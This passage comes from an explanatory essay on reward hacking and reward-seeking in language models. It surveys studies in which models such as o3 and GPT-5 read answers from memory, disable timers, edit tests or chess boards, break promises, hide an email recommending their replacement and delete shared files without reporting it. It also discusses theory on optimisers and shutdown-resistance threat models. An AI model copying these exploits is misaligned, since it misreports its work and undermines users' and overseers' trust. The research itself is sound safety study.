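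Companies also release systems with known faults if they are useful enough. OpenAI's o3, a language model released in April 2025, was widely used for programming and had plenty of common sense, but it also cheated on some of the tests people gave it.

### Asking o3 what the user wanted

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gave o3 difficult programming tasks and described the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software had already calculated the correct answer to compare with the program's. o3's program searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it instead of calculating its own. It also disabled the mechanism that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast.

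METR then asked o3 whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. The program in CoastRunners had no concept of a boat race, so it couldn't have known that nobody wanted it to circle the lagoon, but the same ignorance can't explain o3's behaviour.

An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that o3 considered the user's wishes while writing the program. People also recognise faults in their work that they didn't notice at the time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its exploits were in line with what the user wanted. METR suggests that o3 may have treated the tasks as a kind of game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

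To test this, METR made the intention explicit in a task where o3 had to speed up a program that trains a language model, while keeping the resulting model almost identical to a reference copy. The easy way to cheat is to skip the training and copy the reference. METR ran the original prompt and four versions with an added instruction, 20 times each, and counted how often o3's first response described a plan to game the task.

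| Added to the prompt | Runs with a plan to game the task | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Solve the task in the intended way | 19 of 20 | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| The work will help scientists, with real-world consequences | 14 of 20 | 70% |

With only 20 runs per prompt, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so they are not good evidence that asking for the intended method made things worse. But the instructions didn't solve the problem. METR thought o3 could probably tell that the story about scientists was contrived, so the model might have behaved differently if it had believed the stakes were real.

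METR chose this task because o3 was especially likely to game it. Across all of HCAST, a larger collection of METR's tasks, METR found gaming in only 0.7 per cent of runs, though it may have missed some. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, the set of AI research tasks that includes the training program, perhaps because o3 could read the scoring code there. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often o3 ignored its users in ordinary work, but it is good evidence that a model can describe what a user wants, receive an explicit request to do it, and still plan something else.

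A small replication found that a different kind of instruction worked better. In BlueDot's *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward*, a participant in a one-week course project gave o3 the same task and used GPT-5 to judge the results. o3 gamed the task in all ten runs. Telling it that it had to train its own model and couldn't just copy the reference model made no real difference. Warning it that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification reduced that to three runs in ten.

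The sentence about training described what the user wanted, while the warning was that o3 would lose the score if it cheated. If this result holds up, it fits Bensinger's account quite well, because o3 changed its behaviour when the consequences changed and not when the intention became clearer. But ten runs on one task can't establish that pattern, and the warning may have worked by making the ban on cheating more emphatic.

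On a different task, a polite request made a large difference. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* (2025) tested several models on a task from the research group Palisade. The model has to beat a very strong chess program and has access to the files that run the game. No model of the time could win by playing properly, but a model could win by editing the position on the board. The percentages are the share of runs in which another model judged that the player had tried to cheat.

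| Added to the prompt | o3 | o1-preview | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 16% | 0% |
| Please don't cheat | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Please don't modify the board | 25% | 4% | 0% |
| Please don't manipulate the environment | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| Please win at all costs | 76% | 41% | 0% |

When asked not to cheat, o3 planned or hinted at cheating in a further 24 per cent of runs but didn't try it. When it did try, its attempts were more decisive than under the requests about the board or the environment.

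The same researchers adapted METR's training task so that a model had to give its plan and code in a single reply. o3 gamed this version in 98 per cent of runs, and a plain request not to cheat hardly helped. o3 mostly stopped when the prompt specifically ruled out copying the reference solution. A similar sentence had failed in the BlueDot project, where o3 had to carry out the task and not just describe it. The effect of stating the intention evidently depends heavily on the wording and the task.

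Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model released a month after o3, never tried to cheat at chess, even when the prompt asked it to win at all costs. It did consider or hint at cheating in 27 per cent of those runs. Both models were capable enough to understand that editing the board isn't playing chess, so a difference in understanding is unlikely to explain why o3's rate was 72 per cent and Claude Opus 4's was zero. The gap more likely comes from how the two companies trained their models. These percentages may not hold for the much stronger models released since.

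## Are trained AI systems optimisers with goals?

Claude Opus 4 never tried to cheat at chess, which doesn't fit easily with the premise that a system picks whichever option scores best on its specified objective. Nobody writes a language model's internal workings by hand, so researchers have to find out whether it has an objective at all. Training favours models that score highly, but a model produced by optimisation may not itself optimise anything.

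### Bottle caps, missiles and balls in bowls

Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* gives the usual counterexample to the definition that a system optimises for a goal if the goal would fare worse without the system, or with its parts scrambled at random. A bottle cap meets this definition for the goal of keeping water in the bottle, since the water would spill if the cap were missing or crushed. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation in bits has the same weakness, because it also compares a result with what would have happened without the optimiser.

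The definition also rejects some real optimisers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrows a kind of thought experiment from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which someone freely chooses an act that a hidden mechanism would otherwise have forced on them. For example, a sailor might steer skilfully into harbour in a boat whose autopilot would take over if nobody were at the wheel. The boat would have arrived either way, so by the definition the sailor isn't optimising.

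Filan worried that programmers might train a network to earn high reward without realising that it had itself become an optimiser, choosing actions by its own measure, which had so far correlated closely with the reward. If the two diverged in a new situation, the network would follow its own measure.

The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* requires an internal search. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, thinks this covers only half of what people mean by optimisation. In *Selection vs Control*, he separates selection, which can try out many candidates and keep the best, from control, which has to steer a single course. A heat-seeking missile is a controller because it gets one flight and turns towards more heat as it goes. *Control vs Selection* contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport its owner anywhere and back, so the owner could inspect many places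 before choosing one.

Training is mostly selection, since developers can run a network on the same problem thousands of times and strengthen whatever did best. A finished model working on a user's files is more like a guided missile, because it often can't undo what it has done, although it can compare plans in its reasoning before it acts. A system can also be dangerous without searching through alternatives, as a guided missile is.

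Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, proposed a definition in 2020 that doesn't depend on how a system works. Under this definition, an optimising system tends to end up in a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball in a bowl meets this definition to a small degree, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the sides and does so again after a push. A bottle cap doesn't meet it, because it doesn't go back on after someone removes it.

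This makes optimising a matter of degree. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, moves towards a win from a huge range of positions and against opponents who are trying to stop it. A language model trained only to predict text has no such target, because it continues whatever kind of text it is given, whether a recipe or a quarrel. Training on rewards changes that. A model that keeps rewriting a program until the tests pass, whatever errors come up, is converging on a target in Flint's sense. Its behaviour doesn't show whether that target is working code, passing tests or the reward that usually follows them.

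### What a reward does to a network

People often describe reinforcement learning as teaching a system to want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this confuses the tool with the result. The training procedure uses reward to reshape a network, and the network need not end up seeking it. One of the simplest training rules shows the difference:

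change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, α for the step size, R for the reward, and π(a) for the probability the network gave to the action it took. The last term, a gradient, is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more likely.

Suppose a network's only parameter is the log-odds of turning left. It starts at zero, so the chance of a left turn is 50 per cent. The network turns left, and the reward is 1. With α = 1, the parameter rises by 0.5 and the chance of a left turn becomes 62 per cent. A reward of 2 would have made it 73 per cent. The reward only sets how far the parameter moves. The network doesn't receive R as an input, and nothing in the rule gives it a concept of reward.

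When an action earns reward, the training update strengthens whatever computation led to it. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) calls such computations cognitive patterns and repeats Turner's example of a robot that grabs rubbish whenever it detects some near the centre of its view. If grabbing rubbish earns reward, training will strengthen this pattern. The robot may become very good at earning reward even though it represents only rubbish and has no representation of reward.

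Training can also strengthen a habit that nobody meant to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The agent was competent and loosely had a goal, but that goal was neither the reward nor what its designers wanted. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that the salient features of the environments drove how the agents generalised.

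So AIXI, which plans for reward because Hutter defined it that way, is a poor guide to what a trained network will pursue. But Turner's argument doesn't show that networks never seek reward. If a network has learned what graders are, working out what the grader will like can lead to reward, so training can strengthen that computation like any other.

### The coherence argument

Another argument is that very capable systems will have consistent goals of some sort, however they acquired them. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a plum and a plum to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. Starting with the apple, it pays for the plum, then the pear, then the apple again, and has lost three pence for nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices under uncertainty meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the average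 of some utility function. Some writers infer that capable systems will come to look like utility maximisers, since making its preferences consistent is an obvious way for a system to avoid such losses.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the conclusion is much weaker than it seems, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that does nothing but twitch perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Even the agent with the fruit makes no mistake if it values swapping.

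On this reading, the premise that a system picks the best-scoring option is true of everything, so it predicts nothing. It becomes predictive only if we restrict the objective, for example to facts about the world such as how many paperclips exist, and require it to be simple enough that we can use it to work out what the system will do next. Yudkowsky's test for calling something an optimiser includes a similar requirement. The twitching robot fails this test because writing down its utility function takes at least as long as listing its twitches.

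Shah's point is correct, so no theorem about consistency can show that advanced AI will pursue outcomes the way Muehlhauser and Helm's superoptimiser does. Training might still produce such systems. Companies train models on a great many tasks to bring about particular results, such as a repaired program. Experiments are needed to find out whether this makes the models more single-minded.

### Consistent errors and messy ones

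In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, now a researcher at Anthropic, suggested that more intelligent entities are usually less coherent, meaning that their behaviour is harder to describe with a single goal. He based this "hot mess" theory on a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. This is suggestive at best, because an ant has few opportunities to contradict itself and we see little of its life, while the inconsistencies of famous people are well known.

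Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same tendency in language models, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author. They split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour scatters around that average. If a lift always stops 3 centimetres too high, its average squared error is 9, all from bias. If it stops 3 centimetres too high half the time and 3 centimetres too low the other half, the error is still 9, but all from variance. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A machine that skilfully pursued the wrong goal should have errors that come mostly from bias, as in the first case.

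The researchers gave each model the same question at least 30 times and compared the answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and a questionnaire about attitudes that might make an AI dangerous. When asked about the possibility of being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample.

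Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so to control for difficulty, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were still much more incoherent, although about as many of them were right.

Model size had a less regular effect. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to imitate each step of an optimiser descending towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue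 it reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The measure is a ratio, however, which makes that conclusion weaker than it sounds. Here is a case with invented numbers.

| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 6 | 4 | 10 | 40% |
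| Larger model | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 75% |

The larger model is more incoherent by this measure, but its answers vary less than the smaller model's and it makes far fewer mistakes. It is better in every respect that affects how reliably it can carry out a plan.

Variance is also fairly easy to reduce. Averaging o4-mini's answers over several attempts at a question divided the variance by the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. If bias² and variance start out equal, averaging 32 attempts lowers error-incoherence from 50 per cent to 3 per cent. Hägele and colleagues reply that a system acting in the world often can't retry an action. This is true of sending an email but not of writing a program.

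They also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Only a tiny fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave would optimise a fixed objective, so nobody should expect a model to become an optimiser without a lot of effort. But only a tiny fraction amount to good chess either, and training still produces models that play it well. Developers also put a great deal of effort into making models complete long tasks, which a model won't do if it strays from the task.

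Hägele and colleagues themselves raise the most important limit for the argument about unintended means. They chose tasks with clear targets, where they believe the specified objective hardly differed from the intended one. When the objective is badly specified, part of the bias comes from the objective itself, and greater capability does not remove it. Suppose a flawed score contributes 3 units of error however good the model is. If variance falls from 4 units to 0.1 and there is no other error, error-incoherence drops from 57 per cent to 3 per cent, and nearly all the remaining failures are consistent. The CoastRunners boat's circling was a failure of this kind. Hägele and colleagues rightly say that their results make research on reward hacking relatively more important.

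### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In those tests, the designers want the correct answer and a grader would reward it, so a good model gives that answer whether it is following the designers' wishes or the grader's. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish the two. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker's behaviour should therefore change when those beliefs change.

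The researchers trained beliefs about the grader into the model, because capable models that are simply told what a grader likes often suspect a test and respond to what they think the tester wants. They generated thousands of fictional documents, including blog posts, internal memos and academic papers, that all took some claim for granted, and trained the model on them. One claim was that OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher marks to Python programs that build lists with a compact expression called a comprehension. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

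Early attempts ran into a problem. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. So the researchers put the parties in conflict. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy to believe the reverse. Their measure is the difference between the two copies:

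gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the users prefer them)

If the copies use comprehensions 70 and 30 per cent of the time, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If the model follows its users, the gap is negative.

They first tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, so they knew which party each should favour. On short programming tasks, the gap identified the right party every time. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

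The main experiment used four checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run that made o3 more capable. None had gone through safety training. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three points of programming style, the six possible pairings of four parties, and two directions of belief. The fourth party was a fictional EU law, included because a model should have little reason to follow it. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party opposed the grader. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more obedient to every party. The growth was clear on some tasks but doubtful on others.

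Programming style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool that it needs to finish its task. This time, one copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task no matter what and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

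| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewards finishing had little effect. The belief that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise, even though the documents in that case said that the leadership wanted the task done at all costs. A second test, in which a model is pressured to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

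This is much better evidence than a transcript in which a model mentions its grader, since the researchers changed the belief and saw the behaviour change as a result. Højmark and colleagues describe one such transcript, in which a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, noticed a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even ones, and answered 4. Models may also think about graders without saying so. Anthropic reported that when researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

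Still, the o3 results come from unreleased checkpoints without safety training, mostly on programming tasks. A difference between the sets of documents might also have favoured the grader by accident. The definition of a reward-seeker includes a model that pleases its grader only to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification, and we can't tell from the gap which kind a model is.

Not every model trained this way shows the effect. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not replicate the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on checkable problems. One small project can't overturn the o3 finding, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't turn every model into a reward-seeker, and the amount and kind of training may matter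 a great deal. Højmark and colleagues also found a large difference between two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat on tests. That training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. One prediction is that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

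A toy example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model starts with a separate habit for each environment and a very weak tendency to work out what the grader rewards. Each habit is a thousand times as strong as the tendency, and training doubles the strength of either one every time it could have earned the reward. After 20 rounds in a single environment, both have doubled 20 times, so the habit is still a thousand times as strong. If the 20 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten environments, each habit is useful in only two rounds and becomes four times as strong, while the tendency is useful in all 20 and becomes about a million times as strong. The tendency ends up roughly 260 times as strong as any of the habits.

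*Physics of RL* also uses a toy model and reaches a similar conclusion. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it is at the start. The variety needed, plotted against the starting probability on logarithmic scales, forms a nearly straight line, so each tenfold drop in that probability multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

The argument's weak point is that reward-seeking isn't the only strategy that works everywhere. A model that tries to do what its designers meant will also score well in every environment where the grader is accurate. Varied training environments are a reason to expect a general strategy to beat a collection of narrow habits, but they don't favour reward-seeking over doing what the designers meant. Inaccurate graders do favour reward-seeking, because a model that follows the grader scores higher wherever the grader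 is wrong. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that if reward-seekers are plausible, so are several related motivations, which carry different risks. The framework is a good way to turn such arguments into measurements, but the toy calculations can't show which strategy a real training run will produce.

### Where the argument needs goals

A system can use unintended means without having internal goals. Training tries out behaviour and strengthens what scores well, so if the best-scoring behaviour it finds is a loophole, it will tend to produce a system that uses that loophole. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves a version of this for agents that must weigh a task against a second objective. In a sandbox where only the task counts, selection favours the agent that always takes the best action for the task, whatever objectives its designers gave it, because selection depends only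 on what an agent does.

The same goes for selection after training. If a company has a model write a thousand programs and keeps the one that scores highest on an automatic test, the company and the test are doing the optimising. The theorems about selecting for an imperfect score apply directly, even if the model has no aims. Turner's point about reward and Shah's about utility functions are not objections to this form of the argument, and incoherence matters only if it stops the search from finding the loophole.

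Selection by score doesn't explain as easily why a system in a situation unlike its training would use harmful means that nobody had ever rewarded. Something in the system has to carry over to the new situation, and a habit such as circling three targets is useless outside the lagoon. A system that represents an outcome and works out how to reach it can invent a method that suits the new situation. The outcome might be reward, but it could also be something like moving right, as the coin-seeker habitually did, if the system planned how to do it.

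Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the boat to separate reward-hacking from reward-seeking. The boat earned a high score by unintended means but had no notion of reward. A language model can seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might see that it could write a program to fool the tests, reason that a grader would probably notice, and solve the problem honestly instead. Its behaviour is exactly what its designers wanted, but may change once it concludes that nobody is checking. Meinke believes that models are now fairly generally reward-seeking, which is a stronger claim than the mixed results from o3 and Olmo support.

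The doomsday argument needs more than either of these. A machine that resists being switched off, or gathers resources for years to serve some final aim, has to keep that aim through a long series of actions and unfamiliar obstacles. It doesn't have to be perfectly coherent, since people carry out long and terrible plans without being so. But it has to be an optimiser in something like Flint's sense, which means that it tends to reach its goal from a wide range of starting points and to return to its course when disturbed. On this point, the findings of Hägele and colleagues count against the doomsday argument, at least for the models they tested in long tasks.

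## Do more capable AI systems take unintended means more often?

If the argument about unintended means is right, stronger systems should more often choose options that sacrifice something people value. But in the earlier example with invented numbers, extra strength could make a system more or less likely to use a harmful loophole, depending on whether an honest plan scored higher. Researchers have measured how often language models game their tasks, and the results conflict.

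The question is hard to answer partly because a new model usually differs from an old one in several ways at once. It makes fewer mistakes, has had more training on rewards, and reasons for longer. People also give it harder tasks. Each of these changes could separately affect gaming, and some experiments vary one while holding the others roughly constant.

### From anecdotes to rates

The early evidence consisted of individual cases, such as the CoastRunners boat in 2016. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Krakovna and colleagues collected many such cases in 2020. Rogero says these simple algorithms found their high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident.

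A collection like this shows that gaming happens but not how often, because nobody counted the agents that did what their designers wanted. To measure a rate, researchers need many runs of tasks with a loophole and a reliable way to tell when a model uses it. They have made tasks impossible to complete honestly, planted loopholes that trigger an alarm when used, hidden some tests from the model, and had another model read the transcripts. Studies using these methods don't all define gaming the same way, so their results may not be directly comparable.

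### More capable models

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for programming problems so that they contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a program could pass only by gaming the tests.

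GPT-5 passed the tests 76 per cent of the time when one test in a real software project expected a wrong answer, and 54 per cent of the time when two tests required different answers to the same question. It passed by editing the tests, by treating the particular test as a special case, or by subtler tricks, such as counting how often the function had been called and changing the answer accordingly. On short, self-contained problems where one test expected a wrong answer, it passed only 2.9 per cent of the time.

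More capable models generally gamed these tests more. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which gamed them less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend. They asked coding agents to build 30 complete programs, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. The measure is

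gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden results was smaller. Even the strongest models had some gap. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reward training for models that handle more than text. Larger models gamed the reward less, but the rate was still 11.9 per cent at 32 billion parameters with the better reward and clean data.

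These results conflict less than they seem to. No honest program can pass the contradictory tests in *ImpossibleBench*, so more skill can help a model pass only by helping it cheat. In *SpecBench*, an honest program can pass every test, and stronger models write such programs more often. The two benchmarks resemble the two cases in the invented example, where the best-scoring option was the loophole in one case and an honest plan in the other.

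Many real tasks lie between these extremes and can be solved either honestly or by a shortcut. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on such tasks, such as searching a large log file when a neighbouring folder contains a file of answers. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 88.5 per cent of the tasks and took no shortcuts. OpenAI's o3 solved 87.9 per cent but took shortcuts in 11.8 per cent of runs. Across all 13 models, the correlation between solving tasks and taking shortcuts works out at about 0.26, which is weak evidence of any trend with so few models.

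In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games. An agent might find the solution in a hidden file, or read or change its opponent's private instructions. The software recorded every use of a loophole, so no one had to interpret transcripts. Among 12 models, the correlation between winning honestly and using loopholes was about 0.33, but it dropped to 0.08 without the weakest model.

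The same model could also behave very differently from one loophole to the next. GLM-5.1, an openly available Chinese model, read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of trials but changed them in only 5.7 per cent. GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited bugs in the games' code in 28 per cent of trials. If a model has no single tendency to exploit loopholes, its average rate depends on which ones the researchers planted.

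*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes tests where models look for a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system. The rules limit what they may attack. Every model tested sometimes broke these rules, but more capable models did not do so consistently more or less often. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates over 475 runs each were 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 for GPT-5.5, 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the three OpenAI models can't be reliably ranked.

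In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which looked unremarkable on AISI's tasks, gamed METR's software tasks more than any other public model it had tested. METR normally estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the estimate comes from more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and that METR usually counts gaming as failure. Under that rule, the model's figure was 11.3 hours. If gaming counted as success, it was more than 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR didn't consider either number reliable.

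The newest results count against a simple upward trend. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. The highest rate was 62.8 per cent, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

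Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The seven models with the lowest rates were all made by OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable, so greater capability doesn't force a model to cheat at tasks like these. Since the ranking follows the companies so closely, it probably depends heavily on how each company trains its models. AISI explains its own results the same way.

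Rogero's September 2026 review for MIRI found mixed results on whether more capable models game more often. One study in the review, by the coding company Cursor, found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* found the same general pattern, but the exception was Anthropic's Claude models. Capability alone doesn't easily explain why the exceptions differ.

### Gaming or incompetence?

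The *SpecBench* result needs careful interpretation, because a program can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones without trickery. In one task, agents had to build a database. They often wrote separate pieces of code for combining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each piece passed its own test. When a hidden test used all of them in one query, the pieces couldn't share information and the query failed. One such program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones.

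Zhao and colleagues count the difference of 65 points as reward hacking, although they say this agent didn't do it deliberately. It may have been unable to build a good database. A student who learns each technique separately and fails a question that combines them hasn't cheated. The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the failures involved features that didn't work together or unusual cases that the program couldn't handle.

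One of their experiments helps separate the explanations. They added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the hidden tests unchanged. This should narrow the gap if an agent could build the whole program but had no incentive to do so, and narrow it much less if the agent lacked the skill. On the database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so missing incentives explain most of the original gap there. On a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed.

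The gap therefore reflects both gaming and incompetence, in proportions that vary by task. Stronger models have smaller gaps partly because they are better programmers, so a smaller gap doesn't show that a model is less willing to exploit a test. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting gaming in shorter programming problems. A language model that judged the solutions caught the unambiguous cases very well, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. To measure gaming specifically, researchers should probably read the code as well as count failures.

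Yet the user of a broken database may not care whether the agent cheated. Either way, the agent met the specified objective but missed the intended one, and the failure did not show in the visible score. *SpecBench* is good evidence about how far we can trust a passed test, but much weaker evidence about whether stronger models look for loopholes.

### More training on rewards

We can isolate the effect of reward training by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this with four pairs of openly available models. Developers had made the later model in each pair by training the earlier one with reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and programming.

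The researchers used eight settings, only three of which involved programming. In one, a customer-service agent must end each conversation by sharing a link where the customer can rate it. The researchers measured gaming by how much more often the agent left out the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. In another, the agent sorts a user's emails, including one that recommends replacing the agent with a better assistant. The researchers compared how often it hid this email with how often it hid a similar email about replacing a different assistant. With these comparisons, an agent that just forgets links or hides too many emails won't look as if it is gaming.

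In a third setting, a sales agent is below its quota on the last day of the quarter and could record several invalid sales. In a fourth, the agent has to summarise a set of articles, one of which is an empty file. A program checks only the format of its work, so an invented summary passes.

Reward training raised the rate of gaming in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 per cent in relative terms. A rise from 10 to 27 per cent of runs, for example, would count as 170 per cent. The smallest increase was in Olmo 3, whose earlier version had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two reward-trained models. The next smallest was 56 per cent. On average, gaming rose by 43 per cent in settings without programming and by 301 per cent in settings with it. The models may have learned exploits while training on programming problems and used similar ones in the tests, but the researchers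 couldn't see the training runs to check.

Some of the increase may be due to greater capability. The earlier models had trouble making progress in complicated settings, such as the one with the empty file, and an agent has to be able to finish a task to game it. But gaming also rose in simple multiple-choice settings, where choosing the high-scoring answer takes no special skill. It rose in seven of the eight settings, so the increase doesn't come from one odd test.

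Thaman found a much larger difference in a related comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a base model. Developers trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent, and the gap appeared in all four kinds of task. However, all of the two models' training after the base model differed, so *Reward Hacking Benchmark* treats this as strong evidence of an association but not as a clean test of reinforcement learning's effect.

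In their own study, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared DeepSeek's V3 with R1, a later model with more varied training than R1-Zero, and found an increase of only 56 per cent. The tests were also different, so we can't say how much of the contrast is due to the training. But what developers do besides reinforcement learning on checkable problems evidently matters a great deal. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent on Gray Swan's test would be hard to explain if reward training always increased gaming.

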